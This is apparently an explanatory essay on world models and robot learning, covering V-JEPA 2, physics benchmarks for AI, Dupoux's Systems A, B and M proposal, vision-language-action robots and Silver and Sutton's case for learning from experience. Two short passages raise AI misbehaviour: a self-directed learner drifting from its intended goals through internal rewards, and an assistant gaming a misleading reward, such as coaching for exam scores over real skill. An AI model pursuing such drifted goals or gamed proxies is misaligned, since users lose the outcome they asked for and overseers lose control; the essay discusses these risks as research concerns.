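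A network that must predict every pixel in a video of a ball rolling past a tree on a windy day has to predict every leaf as well as the ball, and nobody can predict the leaves. A JEPA instead predicts a representation of the missing part, which is a vector that a network computes from the picture and can omit the leaves.

Meta's researchers applied the method to video in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), which introduced a system called V-JEPA. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, scaled it up. Their training works like this:

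1. Cut a clip into blocks. Each block covers 16 by 16 pixels over two frames, so a clip of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels has 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 blocks.
2. Hide some of the blocks. A network called the encoder turns the visible ones into vectors.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks, and produces a vector for each hidden block.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the complete clip. Its vectors for the hidden blocks are the targets.
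5. Adjust the encoder and predictor to bring the predictions closer to the targets.

The quantity that training reduces is

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

where x is the clip with blocks missing, y the complete clip, E the encoder, P the predictor, Δ the positions of the hidden blocks and Ē the slow copy of the encoder. The double bars mean adding up the absolute differences. If the predictor produces (0.5, 0.2) and the target is (0.7, 0.1), the loss is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

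A model can score perfectly on this loss without learning anything. If the encoder and its copy produce zeros for every clip, the predictor only has to produce zeros too. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) describes this failure, called representation collapse, as all representations converging to one constant vector.

V-JEPA 2 has two defences against collapse. First, the symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the targets as fixed, so it cannot reduce the loss by changing the targets to suit the predictions. Second, the copy's weights are a moving average of the encoder's past weights. If the average keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step, the copy moves only a thousandth of the way towards the current encoder. These defences work in practice, but a collapsed network would still have a loss of zero.

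A newer version changes the loss itself. In the form that *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses for robots, it is the average of

‖P(E(o), g(a)) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E)

where o and o′ are observations before and after an action a, and g turns the action into a form the predictor can use. R is a penalty that discourages the encoder from giving every observation the same vector, and λ sets its weight. An encoder that always produced zeros would make the first term zero but would pay the penalty.

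*Rethinking JEPA* describes an even simpler solution. Its researchers trained a target encoder to reconstruct pixels, froze it, and then trained a second network to predict the encoder's vectors. The target cannot collapse because it is frozen. The method's success also weakens the case against reconstructing pixels, since an encoder trained that way produced usable targets.

### Models that generate the video

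Other laboratories build world models that generate images. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through for a few minutes, at 24 frames a second. World Labs, co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, generates three-dimensional scenes. The chip maker Nvidia develops Cosmos, a family of video-generating models. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which works on JEPA-style world models.

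A generator can produce one plausible arrangement of leaves without accurately predicting where each leaf will go. People can look at its output, and other AI systems can practise inside it. But it uses computing power on leaves that don't affect where the ball goes. A JEPA avoids that computation, but it produces nothing that anyone can watch. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes the change as going from predicting what the world will look like to determining which representations are consistent with it.

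### From a million hours of video to a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on a million still images and more than a million hours of internet video, over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. The largest encoder had about a billion weights.

A network trained this way can fill in missing parts of a video, but it cannot represent what would happen if a robot moved its arm. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million weights, on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm operated by people using remote control. The predictor received the representation of the current frame, the position of the robot's hand, and seven numbers describing how the hand moved, turned and gripped next. It had to predict the representation of the frame a quarter of a second later. The recordings included both successful and failed attempts,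 without labels to tell them apart.

Someone who wants this system, V-JEPA 2-AC, to move a cup gives it a picture of the cup in its new place. The system then looks for the action a that minimises

‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where s is the position of the hand, z the representation of the current camera image and z_g that of the goal picture. It finds one by the cross-entropy method. It draws 800 actions at random, predicts the result of each, keeps those that come closest to the goal, and draws the next 800 from around them. After ten rounds the arm makes the resulting move, the camera takes a new picture and the search starts again. Each move takes 16 seconds to plan.

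The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to copy people's actions from over a million robot recordings, and with a Cosmos model that they adapted to the same robot. The table shows successes out of ten in the laboratory where they tested all three.

| System | Reach a point | Grasp cup | Grasp box | Pick up and place cup | Pick up and place box |
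|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosmos | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 10 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

With only ten trials, eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Chance may also explain why V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded more often at placing the box than at just grasping it, even though placing it requires grasping it first. Octo is a much smaller network, so its poor results don't show how much watching video helped V-JEPA 2-AC.

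The comparison with Cosmos depends heavily on speed. Cosmos needed four minutes to plan each move, even though the researchers limited it to 80 actions per round. V-JEPA 2-AC considered ten times as many actions in 16 seconds. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) calls this a 15-fold advantage, but the advantage per action was about 150-fold. More computing power might have improved the Cosmos results, but a robot that takes over an hour to move a cup would still be too slow to be of much use.

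V-JEPA 2-AC needed a lot of help from the researchers. They tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. For the pick-and-place tasks, they also supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. Without these pictures, the system would have had to plan further ahead. That is harder because each prediction builds on the last, so errors accumulate, and because the number of possible plans multiplies with every step. With ten options at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans.

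*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) raised the success rate for grasping with a real robot by 20 percentage points. One change was to compute the loss on the visible blocks as well as the hidden ones, which encourages the encoder to record where things are. Unlike some robots that learn by acting, this one does not get better at grasping with practice.

### Testing machines the way psychologists test babies

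V-JEPA picked the impossible video 98% of the time on IntPhys, the first widely used version of the infant test for machines, but the scenes were simple. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with realistic scenery and, in many clips, a moving camera. It tests whether a model recognizes that objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along unbroken paths and block one another.

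Each scene comes in four versions. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either changes direction or carries straight on. Changing direction is possible only with the brick, and carrying straight on only without it. A network cannot do well by always treating the same motion as implausible, because each motion is possible in half the versions that show it.

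The table shows the percentage correct, with 50% for guessing. The held-out scenes are a separate, difficult set whose answers Meta keeps private.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
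| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |

If anything, the main-set scores overstate the models' ability, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. Gemini and GPT-4o are general models that accept images as well as text, and the researchers asked them directly whether each video was plausible. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. V-JEPA's drop from 98% to 54% is more informative, because the same kind of knowledge should have carried over from simple scenes to realistic ones.

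It is also unclear what the prediction error measures. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. On average, V-JEPA 2's error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not the platform was there. If the model understood support, its error should have been higher when the ball stopped over the gap, but also when it fell through the platform. A researcher who tested only the gap would have concluded that V-JEPA 2 understood support.

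Hristov and colleagues then classified an event as impossible if the error exceeded a single threshold. This rule was right 53.9% of the time and wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible events. In other videos, a smaller V-JEPA 2 model made larger errors when the researchers replaced a clip with one repeated frame, although a still picture breaks no physical law. Shifting the colours throughout a clip made the errors smaller.

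V-JEPA 2 may still contain some knowledge of physics that the standard test, which measures prediction error, can miss. Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, and it distinguished possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 about 58% of the time, a modest eight points better than chance. The same method did no better than chance with a network trained to reconstruct pixels.

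Xu and Cai checked whether the error rises in the right part of the picture. They trained a V-JEPA network on head-camera video from babies and young children, then compared its average error over the whole picture with its error where the impossible thing happened. Early in training, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs of clips. The network was right on 66 pairs by the first measure and 71 by the second, both fewer than half. On a test of whether objects follow unbroken paths, another network, trained on different head-camera footage, scored about 80% when Xu and Cai used the whole picture but 54% when they used only the relevant place, so much of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the scene.

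Xu and Cai's network processed about 1,500 hours of video during training, counting repeats. A five-month-old who is awake ten hours a day has been awake for about as long in total. Yet that network, the other head-camera network and two networks trained on far more video, taken from the internet, all scored below 50% when tested on whether a moving object keeps its direction.

Video generators are harder to test this way because many start from a written description and have no earlier frames from which to predict later ones. *LikePhys* (2025) instead compares the probabilities a generator assigns to physically possible and impossible videos.

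Newer tests of general models require numerical answers. *TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 410 questions about 200 real videos. In one kind of problem, the model has to calculate the kinetic energy of a moving hand by estimating its speed from the video and looking up a typical mass for a hand. A hand of 0.4 kilograms moving at 2 metres a second would have ½ × 0.4 × 2² = 0.8 joules. The best of six models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, answered 50.4% of the questions correctly. Most questions call for a numerical estimate, so this is far better than guessing, unlike a score of 50% on IntPhys 2. Sun and colleagues give no human score for comparison, and stronger models were available by the time they published in November 2026.

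Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *QuantiPhy*, tested models on more than 3,300 questions about size, speed and acceleration, and found that they relied more on remembered facts about the world than on the video they were shown. A model can get an ordinary car's speed about right without measuring anything, but the same habit would mislead it about a car moving unusually slowly. People also guess from experience, but a baby in the drawbridge experiment has no such facts to draw on and can respond only to what happens.

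### Systems A, B and M

Even perfect video prediction would not determine what to watch or when to stop watching and try something. Dupoux and colleagues propose an architecture meant to determine both, in which System A observes, System B acts and System M coordinates the two.

System A helps System B in several ways. Learning by trial and error is hard for a robot partly because a camera image contains so many numbers, and System A can compress the image. In an earlier experiment with Atari games, a reinforcement learner that used a compressed version of the screen did as well as one given a hand-coded description of the game's state. System A can also supply a world model, which lets System B predict the results of actions before taking them. DeepMind's MuZero does this in Go, chess and video games. Improvements in System A's predictions can also serve as a reward for exploring, as they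 did for the robot dog of the 2000s.

System B, in turn, gives System A better things to observe. A child who can't tell whether a shape on the carpet is a toy or part of the pattern can push it to find out. Actions taken for other reasons can also help, as when a child crossing the kitchen to get a biscuit sees the table from new angles.

Imitation needs both systems. A child who watches an adult tie a knot has to work out which movements matter, adapt them to smaller hands, try them and correct the result. Robot builders usually avoid the need to adapt movements by having people operate the robot's own arms, as in the 62 hours of recordings used to train V-JEPA 2-AC. This limits the training data to what people have demonstrated on a robot, even though millions of hours of video show people doing things with their hands.

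System M would not process images or movements itself. It would monitor a small number of signals and use them to connect or disconnect Systems A and B and a memory of past events. Dupoux and colleagues group the signals into three kinds:

- signs of how well learning is going, such as uncertainty, novelty and prediction error;
- situations that evolution has marked as important, such as a direct gaze, a steep drop or an object approaching fast;
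- signals from the body, such as tiredness and pain.

To account for learning by being taught, the design proposes that a parent's direct gaze might make System M send the parent's next words to System A with extra weight. During sleep, System M would disconnect the senses and muscles and replay memories through the other two systems. Imagination would work similarly during waking hours, with System M feeding memories into the world model and System B practising on the results.

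Dupoux and colleagues suggest fixing System M at birth. They admit this may seem extreme, since people learn new ways of learning at school, but they argue that a fixed controller that pays attention to teachers already makes such learning possible.

Each part of the design relies on the others. System A needs the experience that System B's actions produce, System B needs System A's representations to act sensibly, and System M needs reliable signals from both. To get all three started, the researchers propose an optimisation on two levels, modelled on evolution and childhood. A set of numbers φ plays the part of the genome:

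choose φ to minimise L(A₀, …, A_K, B₀, …, B_K)

with (A₀, B₀, M) = Init(φ) and (Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env)

The inner level is one simulated life. Init builds the three systems from φ, and A and B then learn step by step in an environment, Env, while M stays the same. At the end, L measures how badly that life went. The outer level changes φ and repeats the process. People would write only L and the environments.

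Training the outer level would take an enormous amount of computation, because each whole life provides only one data point, and Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions. If each life lasted one simulated year and the simulator ran a thousand times faster than reality, a million lives would take 1,000 years on one machine. Many machines could share the work, but the simulated world would also have to be rich enough for what the system learns there to apply in the real world. The researchers suggest starting with simple environments and gradually making them more varied.

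This is still a proposal, though parts of it exist separately, including agents that plan with learned world models, methods that replay the most surprising memories more often, and programs that switch between quick reactions and slow search. Nobody has built the complete System M or developed all three systems together. Dupoux and colleagues call their design a tentative blueprint and say that fully autonomous learning of this breadth is "probably decades away".

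It is less clear that AGI would need System M. As the researchers point out, engineers now do its job by choosing the data, setting the order of training and checking the results. Leaving that job to people makes a machine less autonomous and slower to adapt to a new place, but it doesn't obviously limit how skilled the machine can become. An AI system that could do the engineers' work could also take over this job without a controller modelled on evolution. The case for System M is stronger where no engineer is at hand, for example in a home robot whose owner has just moved the furniture.

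Dupoux and colleagues warn that a system that decides for itself what to explore is harder to keep to its intended goals. Animals evolved to reproduce but act on indirect rewards such as pleasure and curiosity, which can lead to addiction, and a machine with similar internal rewards might go wrong in similar ways. The researchers suggest that people should be able to inspect System M and intervene in it.

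### A world model that adapts while it plans

Most world models, including V-JEPA 2-AC, stop changing once training ends. If a block is heavier than expected, such a model makes the same wrong prediction on every attempt. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), a project of New York University and AMI Labs, corrects the model between moves.

The system plans as V-JEPA 2-AC does and carries out the first part of its plan. It then compares the representation it predicted with the one it computes from the new camera image, makes one small adjustment to its weights to reduce the difference, and plans again. The loss is the same kind that trained the model in the first place, averaged over the five most recent moves:

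(1/5) Σᵢ ℓ( P(E(oᵢ), g(aᵢ)), sg(E(oᵢ₊₁)) )

where ℓ measures the distance between the predicted and actual representations. Nobody has to label anything or supply a reward, because the next image shows what the action did. By default only the last layers of the encoder and predictor change. In tests on several world models, the adjustment added between 0.01 and 0.03 seconds to each round of planning.

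In one simulated task, a round pusher has to slide a block into a given position. Wang and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 recordings with a block of a single shape. On that shape, the model succeeded 28.1% of the time with its weights frozen and 60.8% when it adapted them during the task. A frozen model trained on 16 times as many recordings succeeded 43.5% of the time. In this case, a little learning during the task helped more than a lot of extra training beforehand, which bears directly on how much experience a machine needs. Adaptation also nearly doubled the success rate on shapes that were missing from training.

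The gains were smaller where the frozen model already did well. In a maze with familiar physics, success was essentially unchanged with one of the two planning methods, going from 82.7% to 83.3%. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, it rose from 53.3% to 66.0%, and to 78.7% when the researchers adjusted the predictor's first layer instead of its last. No single choice of layers was best everywhere, so a person still has to choose them or accept a reasonable default.

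Adaptation also worked less well when the researchers coloured the block red. The model had probably learned to use colour to distinguish the block from the mark showing its target, and a few small adjustments could not change this. When Wang and colleagues turned the adapted model's predictions back into pictures, a red block came out grey, like the one in training, and an unfamiliar shape came out as a similar familiar one. The model was using its existing representations better but had not acquired a new concept. Wang and colleagues suggest extending the method by combining it with continual and active learning.

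In Dupoux and colleagues' terms, this system combines a world model from System A with the actions of System B, and each helps the other. It has no System M, because its designers set it to update after every move. It also chooses actions only to reach its goal, never to learn about something it is unsure of, whereas a toddler will push a strange block just to see what happens.

All of these tests took place in simulation, and the adapted weights last for only one attempt. The next attempt starts from the original model, which keeps the model from forgetting what it knew before but also discards whatever it learned about the heavy block. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) addresses this limitation with a method for making the adjustments persist after the physics of a task has changed.

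## 2023 to 2026: robots that learn by acting

Most robot models developed since 2023 skip the slow search that V-JEPA 2-AC carried out before each move. A single network turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Researchers call this a vision-language-action model, or VLA, and Google announced the first one, RT-2, in July 2023. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with framed photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift, and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did. The model had learned the movement from robot data, which didn't include Swift, and her name and face from the web.

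Google built RT-2 by taking a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, and training it further to generate robot actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that this approach was attractive because roboticists had usually trained a separate policy for each robot, task and place, using datasets several orders of magnitude smaller than those from the internet.

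### From an instruction to a movement

The robotics company Physical Intelligence develops some of the best-documented VLAs. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one with about 5 billion weights. It works like this:

1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with frames from the past few seconds and the positions of the robot's joints.
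2. Text gives the task, such as cleaning the kitchen, and the immediate step, such as opening the fridge door. It also specifies how fast and how well to do it.
3. A separate world model can add pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later.
4. A vision-language model with 4 billion weights processes all of this.
5. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the larger network's internal activity to produce the next 50 commands for the joints. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so this is one second of movement. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 and then switches to a newer set.

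The action expert can't simply learn the average of what people did. If half the demonstrators reached to the left of a jug and half to the right, the average movement would knock the jug over. VLAs often avoid this with flow matching, which trains a network to turn random numbers into plausible movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π\*0.6*, use it in a sister model, where training mixes a recorded action a with random noise ω,

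a_s = s·a + (1 − s)·ω

and reduces

‖(ω − a) − f(a_s, o)‖²

where s is a number between 0 and 1, o is everything the model receives and f is the network's estimate of the difference between the noise and the action. To move, the robot starts from noise and subtracts the estimated difference in small steps. Suppose a joint should turn 10 degrees and the random starting value is −2. The difference is −12, so five equal steps add 2.4 degrees each and give 0.4, 2.8, 5.2, 7.6 and finally 10. A different starting value may lead the robot around the other side of the jug, but the method has no reason to choose the path through the middle.

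### Where the data come from

The web is full of text and pictures, but people leave no record of the commands that would make a robot do what they do. Researchers usually collect this data, as with V-JEPA 2-AC, by recording robots while people operate them by remote control. Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Meituan trained a model on 15,060 hours of such recordings from 12 types of robot, along with 147 million examples of images with text. Amin and colleagues used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

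Robot data are still scarce compared with text, but no longer compared with the roughly 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake. The hours aren't equivalent, but the difference should, if anything, favour the robots, because operators spend their hours on tasks the company has chosen, while a child spends many hours doing nothing with their hands.

Video of people is much more plentiful than robot data. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained a model on more than a million hours of first-person video, or about 170 years of waking life. But video doesn't show how hard someone squeezed, and a robot's gripper differs from a human hand. π0.7 partly avoids this problem by using video to train the world model that produces its pictures of the near future. The world model can learn from video of people what a half-open fridge looks like, and the VLA, which was trained on robot data, produces the movements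 to reach that state.

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists simulation as another source. A robot can make thousands of mistakes in simulation without breaking anything real, but what it learns may fail in a real kitchen if the simulator gets friction or the stretch of cloth wrong. A learned world model can also provide feedback for practice. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with this kind of feedback raised a robot's average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The gains ranged from 5 percentage points on a task where the robot already succeeded 95% of the time to 50 points on a task with a cup.

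Robots can also learn from their own attempts, including failed ones. To test whether poor examples help, Ai and colleagues ranked laundry demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Adding worse examples could make the model worse if the data had no quality labels. With labels, the model kept improving as the dataset grew, because it could learn from a clumsy fold without imitating it.

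Task variety also mattered. Removing the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random 20%.

### Practising on real laundry

A robot that only copies people has trouble once something goes wrong, because skilled operators make few mistakes for it to learn from. Suppose a task takes 100 small movements and the robot has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong. If it can't recover from any mistake, it will complete 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its attempts.

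Amin and colleagues dealt with this by having robots practise. Their method, RECAP, starts with a model trained on demonstrations and improves it in rounds. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake. The reward is −1 for every step, with a large extra penalty for failing, so the robot earns more by succeeding sooner.

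A second network learns to predict the total reward still to come, V. When an attempt is going well, this is just minus the number of steps left. The method then calculates the advantage of an action:

A = rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

where r is the reward, o is what the robot observes and n is how many steps ahead the calculation looks. For example, suppose the network predicts that folding a shirt will take another 500 steps. If it predicts 430 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 430 + 500 = 20, so the robot has saved 20 steps. If the shirt slips and the prediction rises to 520, the advantage is −50 − 520 + 500 = −70.

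The VLA trains on all of these actions, with a few words added to its input that label each action as good or bad, depending on whether its advantage was above a threshold. Corrections by operators always count as good. When the robot later does the job, its input always includes the "good" label. Two standard reinforcement learning methods produced much less improvement on the same data.

The tasks were folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso with a professional machine. On espresso and varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failures. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

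For T-shirts and shorts, the robots improved without corrections. Two rounds of 300 attempts, shared among four robots, raised the number of successes per hour by 50%. Boxes took more attempts, with 600 unaided and 360 with corrections in each round. The robots got slower after the first round, then doubled their speed in the second.

These are strong results on real machines, but the robots did not practice independently. People judged the attempts, put the materials back and retrained the model between rounds. The robots also had no deliberate way to explore, so they found new solutions through random variation or when an operator stepped in. Dupoux and colleagues would say that people were performing the functions of System M.

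### Unfamiliar kitchens

RECAP produced a specialist model for each task. Ai and colleagues then trained a single model, π0.7, on data that included the specialists' practice. It roughly matched the specialists without further training on any one task. It could also peel vegetables, make a peanut butter sandwich and turn a shirt the right way out, tasks that would be hard for a robot according to Moravec's paradox.

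The model was tested in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In 14 scenarios, it received three to six instructions in a row to tidy up, use furniture or clean up a spill. It followed most of them and did much better than two earlier models.

Earlier models often ignored instructions and did what people usually did in a similar scene. To test for this, researchers asked robots to put dishes in the rubbish and rubbish in the dish bin, the reverse of the training data. π0.7 did far better than its predecessors. When asked to move food from a microwave to a fridge, having seen only the opposite, it relied on pictures from its world model.

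π0.7 failed when asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, because the task was new and had too many stages. But a person could talk it through the steps, such as picking up the sweet potato and opening the air fryer. Ai and colleagues then used records of these instructions to train a model that gives them automatically. On five new tasks, the robot did about as well with this model as with a human coach, and nobody had to demonstrate any movements. Turing wanted his child machine to be able to take instructions in a similar way, because rewards and punishments convey so little.

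Success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks but between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones. These figures are uncertain because the training data were so large and varied that the researchers could not always tell whether a task was new.

Other systems also have trouble with new combinations of skills. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) reports that a model in simulated kitchens completed 80.8% of simple tasks it had trained on, 60.0% of longer tasks it had trained on, and only 30.6% of new longer tasks. One exception is a model that, according to a press release from X Square Robot (2026), had an average progress score of 50.0 on familiar tasks and 53.6 on unfamiliar ones. It did about equally well on both, but not very well on either.

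By October 2026 companies were using models like these outside the laboratory. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck without an operator inside it. Another company took four days to teach a two-armed robot to smooth the edges of spacers used in its own assembly. In both cases people collected demonstrations, trained the model, watched it fail and decided what to demonstrate next.

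### A person at the same task

Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with people at folding a T-shirt. The model had learned to fold with lighter robots, but the test used a pair of heavy industrial arms for which there was no folding data. Ten experienced operators, who had also folded shirts with the lighter robots, controlled the heavy arms remotely. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. People made about 30 attempts, so a small difference between the two rates would mean little.

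The comparison is a fair test of controlling an unfamiliar robot, but it doesn't show that the model folds as well as a person. The operators were using a machine that was awkward to control, and they couldn't feel the cloth. With their own hands, they would have been faster and would rarely have failed.

One reason is that the RECAP robots could not feel the cloth. They had only three cameras and sensors for the positions of their joints and grippers, so they had to infer a slipping sleeve from how it looked or how far the gripper had closed. In 1984 Roland Johansson and Gunnar Westling found that people lifting a small object automatically grip harder if it is slippery, and mostly lose this adjustment when their fingertips are numb. Vision can partly replace touch, as the espresso results show, but it helps little when the gripper hides the object it is holding.

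People also adapt faster. In one experiment, a robot trained with RECAP had to fold T-shirts with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position in which it often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time, whereas a person would need to hear the rule only once. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the robot learned only whether each fold had passed, but it illustrates Turing's point about rewards.

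Box assembly allows a rougher comparison of practice time. Each attempt could take up to ten minutes, so two rounds of 960 attempts each would have taken at most 320 hours, or eight 40-hour weeks. Most people would get good at assembling a box much sooner. Newer methods need less practice. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence reported one that speeds up precise tasks with a few hours of data.

Bodies change too. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the roboticist Martin Hebert of Carnegie Mellon University gives the example of someone who wakes up with a sore knee and walks a little differently without thinking about it. The robot that Bongard and colleagues built in 2006 could adapt in a similar way after losing part of a leg, but only for its own simple movements. Google DeepMind (2026) says its Gemini Robotics 2 model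 can adapt to an entirely new body in a few hours, which would be quick for such a large change but much slower than a person's adjustment to a sore knee.

Robots have become better at recovering from mistakes with practice. During one laundry attempt, a RECAP robot's left arm swung up and crumpled a shirt it had already folded, and the robot folded it again. Cheaper robots do much worse. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested several models on a low-cost arm, with 20 attempts at each task. The models moved a pen in 70% to 95% of attempts, but none sorted objects by colour in more than 10%. Failures included unstable grips, poor aim and loops in which the robot repeated itself, whereas a person who had missed three times in the same way would try something else.

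The widest gap between robots and people is in the range of tasks they can do. An adult who can fold a shirt can also change a nappy, carry a sofa downstairs and find the stopcock in a stranger's house. π0.7 is unusually general for a robot model, but its tests were mostly household jobs lasting a few minutes, done with simple two-fingered grippers.

### Which way knowledge flows

Acting through a body has clearly improved robots' physical skills. When Amin and colleagues left the robot's unaided attempts out of its laundry training, it did worse, even though it still had demonstrations and corrections. Its own successes and failures provided useful information that the operators had not. The experiment with the walking and riding kittens also suggested that acting for oneself aids learning.

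Training on web data alone also leaves robots with a lot to learn. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), an extra stage of pretraining designed for robots raised a vision-language model's success from 44% to 72% on two-arm tasks and from 77.5% to 92.5% on short one-arm tasks, though the researchers ran only ten attempts at each task.

It is much less clear that a robot's experience makes a model better at anything else. In the systems described here, general knowledge has mostly passed from text and images to robots. π0.7 starts from Gemma 3, a Google model trained on images and text, and can pick out the object someone would use to eat soup. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a model for reasoning about physical scenes, built on the company's general model Gemini 3.5 Flash.

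Developers even limit how much learning to act can change a robot's vision-language model. In π0.7, errors in the action expert's movements change the action expert's weights but not those of the vision-language model. That larger model still learns from robot data, but by predicting movements encoded as tokens, much as it predicts text. X Square Robot lets actions shape its vision-language model directly, and mixes in 90 million other examples to protect what the model had already learned. The company says the resulting model "preserves broad vision-language capability", which does not show that learning to act improved it.

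These results don't rule out a wider benefit, because the experiments with RECAP and π0.7 measured only what robots did. A better test would be to train one copy of a vision-language model on robot experience and another on the same amount of ordinary video, then ask both about unfamiliar physical situations, such as whether a leaning stack of plates will fall or how to open a stuck jar. If the copy trained on robot experience did better, that would support the view of Fellous and colleagues that acting through a body contributes to general intelligence. An improvement in mathematics or law would be stronger evidence, since those subjects have little to do with handling objects.

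The evidence so far supports a narrower role for a body. An AGI needs one to do physical work, and practice with it greatly improves performance. If AGI is defined without physical skill, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, these robot results give no reason to think it needs a body.

### One model in many bodies

Robots that run the same model can share what they learn from practice. A company can collect their attempts, train the model on all of them and send the new weights to every robot. A parent can show a child how to fold a shirt but can't transfer the movements that years of practice have made automatic.

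Physical Intelligence measured the benefit with Weave, a company that builds laundry robots. Adding Weave's data to the general training reduced missed grasps on Weave's robots by 42% and human interventions by 50%. Both versions of the model had received further training for the job, so the gain came from also including the data in the general training.

The same model can control different bodies. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the same weights controlled both a humanoid robot with two different kinds of hand and a pair of arms on a fixed base. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 could also adapt its technique to the body. Operators of the lighter robots usually tilted the gripper to pick up a shirt, but with the heavier arms the model lowered the gripper straight down. To put shirts into a bag, it used one long arm, whereas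 the smaller robot had used two, one of them to hold the bag open.

Transfer gets harder as the robots' bodies become less alike. An earlier model, π0.5, could set a table with a robot similar to those in its training data, but did very poorly when it had to transfer skills from a large pair of arms to a small one. π0.7 handled that change well, though the robots still had much in common, including similar camera positions and tong-like grippers.

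## 2025 to 2026: whether human knowledge sets a ceiling

The laundry robots folded better after practising than when they had only copied people. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect the same of AI in general. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a system trained to imitate human records can become competent at many things but is unlikely to become superhuman at many of the important ones. To go further, they argue, it has to produce its own data by acting and observing the results.

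One reason human knowledge might set a ceiling is that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human writing that can still improve a strong model. The other is that people often reward a model's answer because it looks good to them, before anyone has tried it, so the model can't learn a strategy that its judges undervalue. For example, an expert might rate a cake recipe by reading it, or someone might bake the cake, eat it and report that it was dry. Both signals come from people, but only the second is what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward, meaning one that comes from the consequences of an action.

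Silver and Sutton imagine agents that go on acting, observing and learning for years. A health assistant might follow its user's sleep and heart rate through a watch. If the user asked to get fitter, a separate network would turn those measurements into a reward, and would be adjusted over time based on the user's satisfaction. Such measurements can mislead. An assistant rewarded for Spanish exam results may teach someone to pass exams without teaching them to hold a conversation. Silver and Sutton say that users' feedback can gradually correct a bad reward, but they concede that this isn't guaranteed.

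### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo first learned to predict strong players' moves from about 160,000 of their games, and its predictions were right 57% of the time. It then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In the second game it played a move that, by its estimate, a person would choose about one time in 10,000, so a program that only imitated people would almost never have played it.

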